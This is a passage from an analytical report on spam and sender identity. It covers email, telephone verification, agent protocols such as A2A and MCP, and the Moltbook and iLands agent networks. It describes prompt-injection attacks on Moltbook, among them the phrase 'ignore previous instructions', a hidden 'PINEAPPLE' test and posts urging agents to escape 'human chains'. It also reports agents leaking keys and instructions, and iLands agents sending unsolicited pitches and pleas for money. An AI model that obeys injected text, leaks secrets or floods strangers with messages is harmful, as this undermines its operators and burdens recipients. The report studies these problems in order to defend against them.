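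The signing company also has a conflict of interest, because the caller is its customer. If it gives out A grades too generously, it keeps the customer's business while other people receive the unwanted calls. In May 2026 the FCC therefore proposed stricter conditions for each grade and firmer duties on companies to check the providers that send them traffic. The FCC conceded that its measures are "only as effective as the voice service providers that implement them". Any business that certifies agents for a fee would face the same conflict.

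STIR/SHAKEN is still useful to investigators, who use its signatures to trace illegal calls to their source. The American experience is good evidence that verified identity isn't enough to stop robocalls. But it is weak evidence about how much verification helps, because nobody knows how many robocalls there would have been without it. The American system also suggests an alternative to gatekeeping by large companies. Telephone companies are allowed to accept calls only from providers listed in an FCC database, so a public regulator has much of the control over who can join the network.

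### Evidence that could separate the causes

Researchers could test whether spam blocking drove domain owners to large email providers by studying blocklists that cover whole address ranges, including addresses that sent no spam. They could compare innocent domain owners in listed ranges with similar owners in unlisted ranges. If the blocked owners moved to Google or Microsoft sooner after the listing, refused mail probably caused some of the moves. The comparison would have to account for spammers' preference for cheap hosting companies, whose other customers may be more likely to leave anyway.

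Changes in domain records could also help show whether spam caused the concentration. An owner whose mail keeps bouncing has a reason to hire an outside sender first, which would change the SPF record but not the MX record. An owner who wants an office suite is more likely to change both at once. Archives of domain records go back to 2016, so researchers could count how often each pattern occurred. They could also check whether small servers closed faster after Google and Yahoo introduced their bulk-sender rules in 2024, although those rules mostly affected companies that send a lot of mail.

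An experiment could measure how much using a small mail server hurts delivery. Researchers would register a few hundred similar domains, send wanted messages from half of them through new small servers and from the other half through Google, and ask the recipients whether each message reached the inbox, the spam folder or neither. A large gap would confirm that small servers face a penalty. To find out how often that penalty was the deciding reason organisations moved to a large provider, researchers would still have to ask them, preferably soon after the decision, and include those that had never complained in public.

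Good answers to all these questions would explain email but would not establish a general rule. Spam, free mailboxes, smartphones and cloud computing all spread within about two decades, and there was no global email system without spam for comparison. Usenet, an open system of discussion groups, also filled with spam in the 1990s, but most of its users left for websites instead of gathering at a few large Usenet providers. Berezin points to growing centralisation in the domain name system and in the networks that deliver web content. Receivers in those businesses don't judge strangers' messages, so economies of scale are a likelier cause than spam.

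## What agent protocols require of a sender

A2A has supported logins since its first release, but its specification leaves each operator to decide whether to require one.

### What A2A makes mandatory

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* grades its rules as things an operator must, should or may do.

| Rule | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Encrypt connections when in real use | Mandatory |
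| Provide an Agent Card for an agent that receives requests | Mandatory |
| Enforce whatever login the card declares | Mandatory |
| Check that the client has permission for each operation | Mandatory |
| Limit how fast clients can make requests | Recommended |
| Watch for odd patterns, such as a burst of new tasks | Recommended |
| Declare a login on the card | Optional |
| Name the company behind the agent on the card | Optional |
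| Sign the card | Optional |
| Publish a card for an agent that only sends requests | Absent |
| Put the sender's name in a message | Absent |
| Provide a way to report abuse | Absent |

The rules require more of the agent that receives a request than of the one that sends it. A client needs no agent card, so a stranger can contact an agent without publishing anything. Each message gives the sender's role, but only as "user" for the client or "agent" for the server. The server can identify the caller only through the login.

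A card can declare five kinds of login. An API key is a secret string, usually issued by the agent's operator. HTTP authentication uses a password or a token, which is a temporary credential. With OAuth 2.0, a separate authorisation server issues the token. With OpenID Connect, an identity provider such as Google confirms that the client has an account. With mutual TLS, both sides present digital certificates.

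The same kind of login can be strict or lax. One operator might issue API keys after checking a company's registration papers, while another gives them to anyone who fills in a web form. A2A therefore doesn't guarantee that new identities are hard to get. An operator that accepts any Google account relies on Google to make fake accounts hard to create.

### Who vouches for an Agent Card

To sign a card, the operator puts its contents into a standard order and format, then signs the result with a private key. The signature must identify the key and may give a web address where clients can find the matching public key. A client rebuilds the standard version of the card and checks the signature against it.

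A valid signature proves that the holder of the key approved the card, but the client still has to know whose key it is. An attacker can write a false card, sign it with their own key and include the address of that key, and the signature will be valid. To catch the fraud, the client must already have the real company's key or check that the key's address belongs to that company. A2A allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys, but its verification steps don't include a check on the address.

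Email is stricter about this. Under DKIM, Bob's server uses the signing domain to find the key, and DMARC compares that domain with the one in the "From" line. The developer of an A2A client has to add an equivalent check.

AG2, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose whether to sign and verify cards. According to its documentation, a signature still works after somebody has stored the card or passed it through a catalogue. A client that fetches a card directly from a company's domain over an encrypted connection already has good evidence of where it came from. A signature is more useful for a card from a catalogue, but the client is then less likely to have the company's key. Neither method protects the client's model from instructions that a card's real owner has hidden in it.

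### Web addresses and badges as names

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also mixes strict rules with optional ones. Its *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional. Servers that offer it over the web should use OAuth 2.1, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets out how a program can log in to a server it has never dealt with:

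1. The program's maker publishes a short file at a web address it controls. The file contains the program's name and the addresses to which users may return after logging in.
2. The program gives this web address as its identifier.
3. The authorisation server fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside it matches the address. It may also check the domain against a list of trusted ones.
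4. The user logs in, sees the program's name and approves the request.
5. The authorisation server issues a token for one particular MCP server.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), trust in a client should come from its domain instead of prior registration. As in email, anyone can buy a domain, and the client's maker chooses the name shown on the approval page, much like an email display name. MCP lets clients prove their identity with a key but does not require it. The sample file in the specification uses no secret key and sends the user back to an address on their own computer, so another program on that computer could probably use the same identifier. The user's login is the stronger protection, because a stranger's program still needs somebody with an account to approve it.

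AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure, tries to identify the agent itself. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a company can derive an agent's ID from its existing login provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, or issue the ID itself. The ID leads to a file with the agent's public keys and comes with a badge, a signed statement that can contain the agent's full A2A card. Another company can verify the badge even if it has never dealt with the first.

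AGNTCY notes that a verified badge shows where an agent came from, and that receivers must decide separately whether to trust the issuer. If a receiver accepts IDs that companies issue to themselves, one party can create thousands of them for a Sybil attack. If it accepts only well-known issuers, those issuers control who can take part.

AGNTCY also points out that an A2A request has no field for the skill the client wants to use, so the server has to work this out from the text. An operator therefore can't refuse, say, all refund requests without first having software read them, which adds to the burden of spam. AGNTCY proposes an extension that would have the client declare the operation in advance. The server would use the declaration only to narrow what the client may do, because a dishonest client could declare anything. Nobody has registered such an extension.

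Other proposals are at an earlier stage. The draft *AI-Auth* (2026) applies existing login standards to agents and looks for gaps in them. It is an individual submission to the IETF, which publishes internet standards.

### Signed requests and anonymous tokens

Many agents will visit websites without using A2A. An online shop that gets a request from an unfamiliar program needs a way to tell a customer's agent from a bot that copies its prices. Two proposals would help. Web Bot Auth would give the agent a verifiable name, while Private Access Control Tokens would let another site vouch for the visitor without naming anyone.

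*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed location on its domain. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds a Signature-Agent header with the directory's location. The website receiving the request fetches the public key, verifies the signature and decides what to do with the request. This is similar to DKIM, but the signature covers a web request instead of an email.

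A companion IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let the operator publish a description of the agent, including its purpose and expected request rate. The file uses the same field names as MCP's client files. A site could compare the promised rate with the actual one as a simple measure of the agent's conduct.

Meunier works for Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works for Google. The IETF has set up a working group on the subject. According to natielimelech's *web-bot-auth*, the group was due to submit its main specifications by 30 April 2026, but the June text was still Meunier and Major's own draft. Their earlier version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, carries a notice that it has no formal standing as a standard.

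Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) on 22 June 2026. Tarre (2026), in *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*, lists the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox among its partners, along with the shopping company Shopify. PACT would work in three steps:

1. A site that knows Alice well, perhaps because she has had an account there for years, issues anonymous tokens to her browser.
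2. Alice, or an agent acting for her, visits a shop that doesn't know her, and the browser presents a token.
3. The shop checks that a site it trusts issued the token, then decides whether to let the visitor in.

TechSpot reports that the token would show that a person is involved, or that an agent is acting for one, without revealing who the person is or what else they have visited. Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* describes the tokens as cryptographically blinded. In a typical blinding scheme, the issuer signs a token without seeing its final form, so it cannot recognise the token when somebody later uses it.

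The two proposals differ in who judges the sender. A signed request gives the shop a lasting name it can attach a reputation to, but a new agent has no reputation yet. An anonymous token could get a newcomer in at once, because the issuer has already judged the person behind it. However, the token does not let the shop recognise that person next time, and if they behave badly, the shop may be unable to tell the issuer which of its customers was responsible.

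Anonymous tokens can raise the cost of bulk abuse if issuers ration them. If each account receives 100 tokens a day, an attacker needs 10,000 accounts to make a million requests in a day. If stolen accounts cost 10 cents each and issuers close them after a day, the attack costs $1,000. If the accounts keep working for 30 days, the cost falls to about $33 per million requests. So the issuer's ability to spot bad accounts matters as much as the ration.

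Rationing is technically difficult when nobody can recognise a token. 4n6beat's *Anonymous credentials in the wild* compares two related designs. One lets a user present a credential a fixed number of times, but the issuer cannot cancel it early. The other works like a prepaid balance, which gives the issuer more control but takes more computation per use.

A critic on the blog rud.is (2026) argues that PACT would shut out legitimate visitors with no relationship to an issuer, such as internet measurement researchers, archives and users of unusual browsers. The critic also expects people to farm tokens to sell. If issuers responded by demanding proof from a user's hardware, even more visitors might be unable to get tokens. How serious these problems are depends on how many sites can become issuers and whether shops still admit visitors without tokens. The partners had not yet submitted the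 protocol for standardisation when they announced it.

### Email's weak points in A2A

An A2A server identifies a client by its credential. There is no "From" line to forge, so an impostor must steal a credential or obtain one under a misleading name. This is an improvement on early email, but the protection is lost if the server's agent card declares no login. A message can also contain a false claim about who sent it, and a language model might treat that claim as true even when the credential identifies a different sender.

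Anyone can email a stranger, but an A2A agent can require a login, which may keep strangers from sending it requests. Early mail servers had no such control, since refusing all strangers would have meant losing much of their legitimate mail. An agent that serves a few business partners loses nothing by turning strangers away, but a shop's agent might lose customers.

Bulk limits have the same weakness in agent protocols as in email, because each receiver sees only its own traffic. A client that sends 100 requests to each of 10,000 agents may stay within every agent's limit while sending a million in total. A company that hosts many of those agents could see the pattern, as a large mail provider can.

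A2A gives recipients fewer ways to complain about abuse than email does. SMTP requires mail domains to accept messages to a "postmaster" address, so a recipient has somewhere to send a complaint. An A2A card may give the company's website, but the client, the more likely source of spam, doesn't need a card. A server can reject a task, but the rejection goes only to the client that sent it. A2A also has no equivalent of email's junk button. Outside projects are trying to fill the gap, including the ERC-8004 registries, which record ratings of agents on a public blockchain.

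Unsubscribing applies to updates, but hardly to a single request. A client that has asked a server to send updates about a task can delete that instruction. Someone who receives the updates without asking for them has no right to delete it, because the server must limit deletion to clients with access to the task.

Revoking a sender's access is easier than in early email, where the sender had no credential to cancel. A2A recommends that operators have a way to cancel credentials, but when one operator cancels an API key, the others aren't notified. If thousands of operators accept the same identity provider, that provider can cut off an abuser from all of them by closing one account. It can also cut off an honest client by mistake, so a shared login can create a gatekeeper that the protocol itself doesn't have.

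### Alice's flight through three agents

A2A agents often relay work to other agents. For example, Alice might ask her assistant, agent A, to book a flight. A passes the request to a travel company's agent, B, which passes it to an airline's agent, C. A logs in to B with Alice's account at the travel company, but B logs in to C with the travel company's credential.

B can identify Alice from her account. It then opens a separate task with C, which receives the travel company's credential and a message with the role "user". That role shows only that the client sent the message, not whether a person asked for the flight. B can write that the booking is for Alice, but C has no other evidence of this and may have no indication that A exists.

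B cannot solve this by passing Alice's login on to C, because the travel company's login does not work at the airline. MCP explicitly requires a server to reject any token issued for a different server and forbids it from passing one on. This stops B from using Alice's access elsewhere, but it also means that C gets no proof of her identity unless somebody issues a new credential.

A2A offers a slower solution. C can pause its task and ask for authorisation. B then pauses its own task and passes the request to A, which asks Alice. She logs in to the airline, and C receives her credential through a separate channel, which the specification recommends because every agent in the chain could otherwise read the credential.

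The pause alone does not give C permission to act. According to AGNTCY, a working draft of the A2A rules leaves it to others to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to cancel it. The draft also forbids agents from assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task. If Alice approves a $200 ticket and B then asks for a $900 one, C should not treat the first approval as covering the second request.

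AGNTCY has sketched a token that would record the whole chain. In this example, it would list Alice, B as the agent now acting, A as the agent before it, the task number, the permitted action and an expiry time. AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens yet. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* describes a similar chain, which starts with a "root sponsor" and in which each agent has narrower powers than the one before.

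| What reaches the airline's agent | Whom it can identify |
|---|---|
| The travel company's credential | The travel company |
| That credential and a message that names Alice | The travel company, with an unproven claim about Alice |
| That credential and Alice's own airline login | The travel company and Alice |
| That credential and a signed record of the chain (proposed) | The travel company, Alice and agent A, if the airline trusts whoever signed the record |

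A Web Bot Auth signature from B would confirm only the travel company's domain.

### How far agents resemble open relays

If a stranger uses B to send junk to C, the travel company pays for the work and its name goes on the requests. If C then blocks the travel company, it also blocks honest customers such as Alice. Open relays put their owners in the same position. One request can also produce many others. If a stranger asks B for quotes from 200 hotels, and each hotel's agent spends 2 cents on the answer, that one message costs the hotels $4 in total.

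Unlike an email relay, an intermediary agent decides whom to contact and writes its own request. A spammer would have to persuade or trick the agent into passing on an advertisement, unless it forwards text without checking it. The agent may also know which client started the job, because it can require a login.

C has less information about where a job came from than the victim of an open relay had about where spam came from. An email's header records its route, so an investigator could often trace spam back beyond the relay. A2A does not require B to tell C where a job came from, so C has to ask the travel company, which may have no records because the specification only recommends keeping them.

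Administrators could close a mail relay without harming its main job, but a travel agent that contacted no other agents would be useless. The nearest equivalent to Lindberg's relay rule would be for B to contact others only for logged-in clients, with a limit for each client. The limit's effectiveness would depend on how well B controls new accounts, because if each account could trigger 20 outside requests a day, an abuser with 1,000 fake accounts could still trigger 20,000.

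A2A's update system more closely resembles an open relay. A client can give the server any web address for updates about a task, and the server must try to deliver them there at least once. The specification recommends that servers reject addresses on internal networks and use lists of approved addresses where appropriate, but it doesn't require them to check that the client controls the address. A stranger could therefore start thousands of tasks and direct the updates to a victim. Some updates can include earlier messages from the task, so the victim might also receive text the stranger wrote.

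Operators could fix this by changing how the server behaves, much as administrators fixed mail relays. Before sending updates, the server could send a code to the address and wait for the client to return it, as many mailing lists do with new subscribers. Each false address would still receive one unwanted message, but the stranger could no longer use the server to flood a victim.

### What the rules cannot show about agents in use

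An operator can call its agent A2A-compatible while ignoring half the specification. Ghumare recommends tools that check an agent's card and messages for errors, but a card can be free of errors even if its owner gives credentials to anyone who asks. The JavaScript version of A2A's software reached 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification did, so agents that follow different versions are likely to be in use together.

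Researchers could measure some of this in much the way Hoffman measured open relays. They could download cards from the fixed location on a large sample of domains and count how many declare a login, name a company or carry a signature. To test whether servers enforce the logins they declare, they would have to send each server a harmless request without a credential and see whether it is accepted. They would miss agents whose cards are available only through private catalogues, and agents that only send requests, which A2A does not require to publish a card.

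## Unwanted and hostile messages in live agent networks

Two agent networks, Moltbook and iLands, became known for unwanted messages in 2026. Moltbook is a social network where only agents are supposed to post. Agents on the iLands platform emailed strangers, mostly to look for paid work. Neither network ran on A2A, but both let agents contact people or other agents who had not asked to hear from them.

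### Agents and owners on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts. People can read the site but are supposed to post only through an agent, often one built with OpenClaw, a program that gives a language model control of its owner's computer.

Moltbook soon had 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz, which found the site's database open to outsiders, counted only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Far fewer agents were active. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports 27,269 agents in a public archive of the site by 5 February, less than 2 per cent of the number registered.

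Some of those 27,269 were probably the same party under different names. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination in 3,734 of them (13.7 per cent), such as numbered names, duplicate posts or nearly identical hours of activity. Unrelated agents might keep the same hours by chance. The largest operation published the same text 2,411 times under 136 names, which is harder to explain innocently.

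People could also pose as agents, because Moltbook accepted posts from people and models through the same software interface. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and concluded that people were actively running most of the agents. This evidence is indirect, since an agent on a laptop that its owner shuts at night would show the same pattern. Replies, however, usually came from software. Half of the first comments arrived within 16 seconds of the post.

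The Moltbook studies can measure the hostile text that agents were exposed to, even when a human wrote it. Hidden human authors make the studies much weaker evidence of what agents do when nobody is prompting them.

### Two counts of hostile posts

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, studied the same site over a shorter period, using a different method.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
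|---|---|---|
| Period | 28 January to 5 February | 27 to 31 January |
| Posts | 137,485 | 44,411 |
| Comments analysed | 345,580 | None |
| Submolts | 3,790 | 12,209 |
| Method | Searching for patterns typical of attacks | A language model labelled each post |
| Hostile content | 15,915 attacks | 6.7% of posts manipulative, 1.4% malicious |

The longer study covers fewer than a third as many submolts as the shorter one. The archive that Zhang and colleagues used may have missed many of them, or the two groups may have counted differently. Nearly half the submolts in the archive died within an hour of creation, so occasional snapshots could easily have missed other short-lived ones.

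Of the 15,915 attacks, 61.5 per cent were "API injection", which seems to mean text containing commands for other software. Social engineering, which means persuading a target to do something harmful, was 31.9 per cent, and prompt injection was 3.7 per cent. One social-engineering post urged agents to free themselves from "human chains" by questioning their safety rules.

The low figure of about 590 prompt injection cases depends on a narrow definition. A separate scan in the same study found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents with phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Zhang and colleagues also put hidden instructions in a separate category. One post, for example, concealed a request for agents to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and their username, which would have revealed which agents obeyed text they were only meant to read. Most definitions of prompt injection would include that post.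 Searching for patterns can, however, produce false alarms, because a post that warns agents about an attack may quote it.

Jiang and colleagues tried to judge what each post meant. Two researchers labelled 381 posts by hand. A language model's labels matched theirs on 91.9 per cent of this sample, and the model then labelled the rest. That is good agreement overall, but it is weak evidence that the model can identify rare categories such as malicious posts, which made up only 1.4 per cent of all posts and probably about five of the sample. The two researchers also found harm difficult to define. Their agreement on toxicity was at first only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they had to rewrite their guidelines.

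These differences in method explain much of the gap between the results. Social engineering accounts for about 1 per cent of the posts and comments that Zhang and colleagues examined, while Jiang and colleagues judged 6.7 per cent of posts manipulative. Jiang and colleagues' category is broader and includes flattery, appeals to fear and hostility towards humans. Their figure also excludes comments, most of which were short replies.

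### Votes for hostile posts

Attack posts on Moltbook had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the site rewarded attacks, but a few posts account for much of the difference. The four highest-scoring posts, all social engineering, together had about 2.77 million points. Even if all 15,915 attacks were posts, those four would account for 56 per cent of the attacks' total score. Without them, the attack average would be at most 136, or 2.6 times the average for other posts.

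The votes are also suspect. The top post had 730,718 points, about 27 for every agent in the archive, but only 1,023 comments. An agent called CircuitDreamer had published working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. Jiang and colleagues also found that posts openly asking agents to do something unsafe consistently drew downvotes. The scores are therefore better evidence that somebody could manipulate Moltbook's rankings than that agents preferred hostile posts.

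The comments are more informative. Zhang and colleagues classified 7.5 per cent of responses to attacks as defensive, 4.9 per cent as compliant and another 17 per cent as discussing the attack as an interesting idea. These percentages cover only the agents that replied, and most readers probably didn't, so the 4.9 per cent can't be compared directly with the much lower response rates to email spam. An agent can also write that it will comply and then do nothing. The security company Zenity tested agents' behaviour more directly by intervening on the site.

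Some agents revealed information without any sign of an attack. The same scan found 572 pieces of text that looked like API keys and 6,128 references to agents' private instructions. One account produced more than 8,000 of the scan's 25,376 matches, so these figures don't show how common leaks were among agents.

### Flooding and token promotion

Jiang and colleagues report that greetings and small talk dominated Moltbook at first, and that economics, promotion and politics became more common after the site attracted wide attention on 30 January. Four of the ten most upvoted posts in their data named a cryptocurrency token in the title. Economic posts made up 9 per cent of all posts but about 40 per cent of malicious ones. By 5 February the operation with 136 names was also on the site, repeatedly posting a command to create a token called CLAW.

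Jiang and colleagues labelled only 1,496 posts, or 3.4 per cent, as spam, but they also found one agent that had published 4,535 near-identical posts less than ten seconds apart. At least 3,000 of those posts must have received another label, probably because each looked harmless by itself. This agent wrote about a tenth of all the posts in the study, so the true share of spam was much higher than 3.4 per cent. A limit of one post per minute would have spread its posts over more than three days.

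Harmful posts were also concentrated in time. They reached 66.7 per cent of new posts in one busy period on the afternoon of 31 January, compared with 27 per cent over the whole study if every post not labelled safe counts as harmful. A sample from that afternoon alone would have greatly overstated the overall rate on Moltbook. Both studies ended within ten days of the launch, so they cannot show whether spam kept growing after the initial publicity.

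### The emails from iLands

Users of iLands create agents with names, personalities and often profile pictures. According to the company's documentation, as described in Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines*, these agents can have their own email addresses, research the public web and contact people if they have the right permissions. In August and September 2026 many of them wrote to journalists, academics and software developers.

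| Recipient | Emails reported | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the news site Futurism | More than 12 | Six weeks to 15 September |
| Ernie Smith, a freelance journalist | More than 12 | Three days to 11 September |
| Jeff Sebo, an academic who studies AI consciousness | About 40 | About a week from 9 September |
| Reporters at the news site 404 Media | 3 | A few hours on 15 September |

Smith's account, Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), also mentions half a dozen emails in two days and several in three hours. These counts are compatible if the emails became more frequent on the third day, though favour_ilands (2026), itself an iLands agent, presents them as conflicting in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*. A bigger weakness is that all these figures come from people who received enough emails to write about them, so the figures don't show how many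 emails iLands agents sent in total or how many people received only one.

Unlike ordinary spam, the emails were individually written. One agent told Smith that his website repeated a myth about the origin of the 404 error, then offered to do similar research for a fee. Another advised Kgomo on how to position a publishing tool against its competitors. In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026), Sebo said that nearly all the emails he received from agents began by mentioning his research.

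Other offers, such as describing street-view images or explaining what an AI agent is, had no obvious customer. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child. Yun had received no orders in 26 days and described finding work as "a survival mechanic for me".

The appeals for money followed from how iLands works. Agents spend tokens, the platform's own unit of account, whenever they think, write or carry out a task. A thousand tokens represent about $1 of computing, and a new agent starts with between 3,000 and 10,000. When its balance reaches zero, it enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. The founder, Kaixin Tang, gave these figures in a statement that Smith (2026) reproduced, and said that more than 27,000 agents each spent an average of about 230 tokens a day.

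### Who decided to send them

Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". No outsider has checked this, and iLands had an interest in saying so. The variety of the emails does fit the explanation, though, because an organised campaign would have had little reason to send one person 40 different pitches, some within half an hour of each other.

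Even if nobody ordered the emails, iLands had created the conditions for them by giving agents a shrinking budget, a way to earn money and, in many cases, an email address. In October, a month after apologising for the emails, the company celebrated a successful cold email on its home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*. The page featured an agent called Pip, whose "one careful email" to a philosopher had led to a paid commission. It also mentioned a "First Paycheck program" for agents earning money outside the platform.

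Sebo's inbox also shows how someone can be flooded with email even if no single sender behaves badly. Suppose a tenth of the 27,000 agents each sent one email a week, divided evenly among the same hundred AI experts. Each expert would receive 27 a week. A limit on how many emails each agent can send would hardly help, because every agent would already be well below it. The platform would have to check whether its other agents had recently written to the same person.

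Tang said iLands was reviewing this kind of check, called cross-agent deduplication, along with rate limits and a way for recipients to stop further contact. By 15 September it had added one of these controls. Koebler confirmed that its emails now included a link that let recipients unsubscribe from one agent's emails or from all iLands email. Until then, the emails had no such link. Smith argued that the emails violated the CAN-SPAM Act, which requires a way to opt out.

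Existing email defences were fairly well suited to this case. The agents identified themselves as AI, and the emails Smith received all came from iLands.app, so a receiver could block that domain. Google's rules for bulk senders also apply if iLands sends close to 5,000 messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts, which would happen if about one in five of its agents each wrote to one Gmail user that day.

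### What the emails had to earn

Tang's figures allow a rough estimate of whether the emails paid. An agent that spends 230 tokens a day uses about 23 cents' worth of computing, so 27,000 agents cost

27,000 × $0.23 = $6,210 a day

The smallest starting balance would last an average agent 13 days, and the largest 43. When Tang gave the figures, only 173 agents (about 0.6 per cent) were in Deep Rest, the fate that some of the emails described.

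Tang's figures cover all the tokens an agent uses, so they don't give the cost of one email, which the break-even formula requires. But suppose an agent spent its whole daily budget on finding recipients and writing to them, and charged $25 for a job.

| Emails per day | Cost per email | Jobs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 cents | 1 in 109 emails |
| 10 | 2.3 cents | 1 in 1,087 emails |
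| 100 | 0.23 cents | 1 in 10,870 emails |

At ten emails a day, each email from the iLands agents would cost nearly 300 times as much as a spam email did in 2008. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign made one sale per 12.4 million messages, so the agents would have needed a far higher response rate. Researching each recipient might have achieved that, but nobody has published how many emails the agents sent or how many jobs they won.

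The sales that iLands advertises suggest that the agents were far from covering their costs. Its home page gives prices for five: $105 to improve a business's local visibility, $100 for the rights to two songs, $25 for a history of a tunnel, $25 for a bassline and $20 for a game. They total $275, which would pay to run the network for a little over an hour. Some of these customers may never have received an email. The page is a showcase and probably omits many sales, but even a hundred times as much income would have paid for less than five days.

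The agents could keep going despite losses that would make a spammer stop, because iLands was, according to Tang, paying much of the computing cost. The company may have benefited from the emails' publicity, which doesn't appear in the agents' earnings. It reported 77,508 active agents on 23 October, nearly three times the September figure, although there is no evidence that the emails caused the increase. The break-even formula can still apply to the company if v includes the value of attracting users and investors.

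### An agent with its own mail server

iLands could control its agents' email because it supplied their addresses. An agent can also send mail without such a platform, to judge from one of two emails that the security expert Bruce Schneier published in September 2026. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reproduces both in full but does not verify them, so a person could have written or edited them.

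The first came from an agent that called itself Tenner and said it was running on Anthropic's model Claude. Somebody had given it a rented server, a digital wallet with $4.75, and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It was not allowed to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asked.

Tenner set up a mail server without buying a domain, using a free service that gives any network address a domain name. The name had no MX record, but mail servers fall back on a domain's ordinary address, so Tenner could receive replies. It reported that receiving servers, including those at Google and Proton Mail, accepted six of its seven outgoing messages. A small hosting company refused the seventh because Tenner's network address had no matching name in the domain name system. Only the owner of the address range could add that name.

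Seven messages are too few to show how easily a new server can deliver mail, and a message that was accepted may not have reached the inbox. The second agent told Schneier that most providers refused mail from its server, so it sent its email through another company. Its experience is closer to what Fenollosa and other owners of small servers reported.

Tenner also listed what had stopped it from joining other services. Several sites required it to solve puzzles designed to exclude bots. GitHub, where programmers share code, refused its address because the address belonged to a data centre, and a discussion site deleted a post because the account was less than a week old. By its own account, no service got as far as checking its identity. Sites blocked bots whether or not they admitted to being AIs, so Tenner gained nothing by admitting it, and honest agents have a reason to hide what they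 are.

The second agent described a defence that uses prompt injection against unwanted agents. It had read the sign-up questions on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of the 257 sites that required an application, eight included an instruction meant for machines. The largest of the eight had an instruction for bots to ignore everything else and answer a sum, which a person would recognise as a trap. Such traps are easy to add but only catch agents that obey any instruction they read, so they will probably work less well as models improve.

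### Messages that no person chose

When Gary Thuerk advertised DEC's computers in 1978, he decided what to send and to whom. Storm's operators wrote templates and supplied address lists, even though other people's computers sent the messages. Tenner's operator apparently chose only a goal and three rules. If Tang's account is right, the owners of many iLands agents may have chosen even less, perhaps only a name and a personality.

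Email has always carried some messages that no person decided to send, such as the looping mail in Laurie and Clayton's British records, but those loops repeated existing messages. An agent can find a new recipient, work out what might interest that person and write a message to suit. Filters that look for many copies of the same text will therefore miss much of what agents send.

It is also harder to decide who is responsible. The person who created an iLands agent may not know that it has written to anyone. The company runs the agent and pays many of its bills, but it may not have seen the message either. A rule that punishes only people who knowingly send spam might apply to neither of them. A rule that made the platform responsible for everything sent from its domain would be easier to enforce, since the platform can limit all its agents at once. For an agent like Tenner, the nearest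 equivalent to the platform is the company that rents out its server.

Charges could work even on a sender that doesn't weigh profit against cost, as long as its budget is really limited. A one-cent deposit would equal ten iLands tokens. If recipients kept every deposit, an agent that spent 230 tokens a day could send at most 23 emails a day. But if the company topped up every empty balance, the deposits would only transfer money from iLands to the people its agents had bothered.

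### What the two cases suggest about A2A

Moltbook and iLands show that agents will send unwanted messages when they have an open channel and a reason to use it. A2A could give them another channel. An agent looking for work could find a company's Agent Card at its fixed address and submit a sales pitch as a task. If the company's server required no login, or accepted any free account, its agent would probably read the pitch.

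Neither case shows how many A2A operators have left themselves vulnerable in this way. Moltbook was one website, with public posts and votes that agents could compete for. A2A has no public feed or shared score, so there is less reason to create hundreds of agents that praise one another, unless a catalogue begins to rank agents by their ratings. The iLands agents wrote to people, who could ignore the messages and lose little more than time, whereas a company's agent might process every request, or act on one.

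Abuse on A2A would also be harder for outsiders to see. Researchers could download Moltbook's posts, and annoyed recipients could publish the emails from iLands. A2A requests pass privately between two operators, and the protocol has no shared place for recipients to report bad ones. A shortage of public complaints would therefore be weak evidence that A2A was free of abuse. Operators could provide better evidence by publishing how many requests came from clients they had never dealt with and what share of those they rejected as junk.

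## A public reputation ledger for agents, measured

A2A gives recipients no shared place to report bad conduct, but a separate standard called ERC-8004 does. It keeps its records on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers hold copies of and no single operator can edit. Anyone can register an agent there, and almost anyone can rate it. Because the ratings are public, outsiders can measure how people abuse them, which they can't do with the private scores Google and Microsoft give mail senders.

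The ERC-8004 standard began as an extension of A2A. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) argued in *ERC-8004* that A2A assumed the two agents already trusted each other, and that agents from different organisations needed a way to check strangers first. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later.

### Three registries and their defences

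The identity registry assigns each agent a number and records its owner. The owner can also supply the address of a file that describes the agent and lists its services, such as an A2A Agent Card. The owner can sell the registration, and because ratings attach to the agent's number, a buyer would also take over the agent's ratings.

In the reputation registry, a client rates an agent with a number and up to two labels of its choice, such as "uptime" or "quality". The client can also link to a file with more detail, including proof that it paid the agent. If the client withdraws a rating, the ledger still shows it, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can post a reply to a rating.

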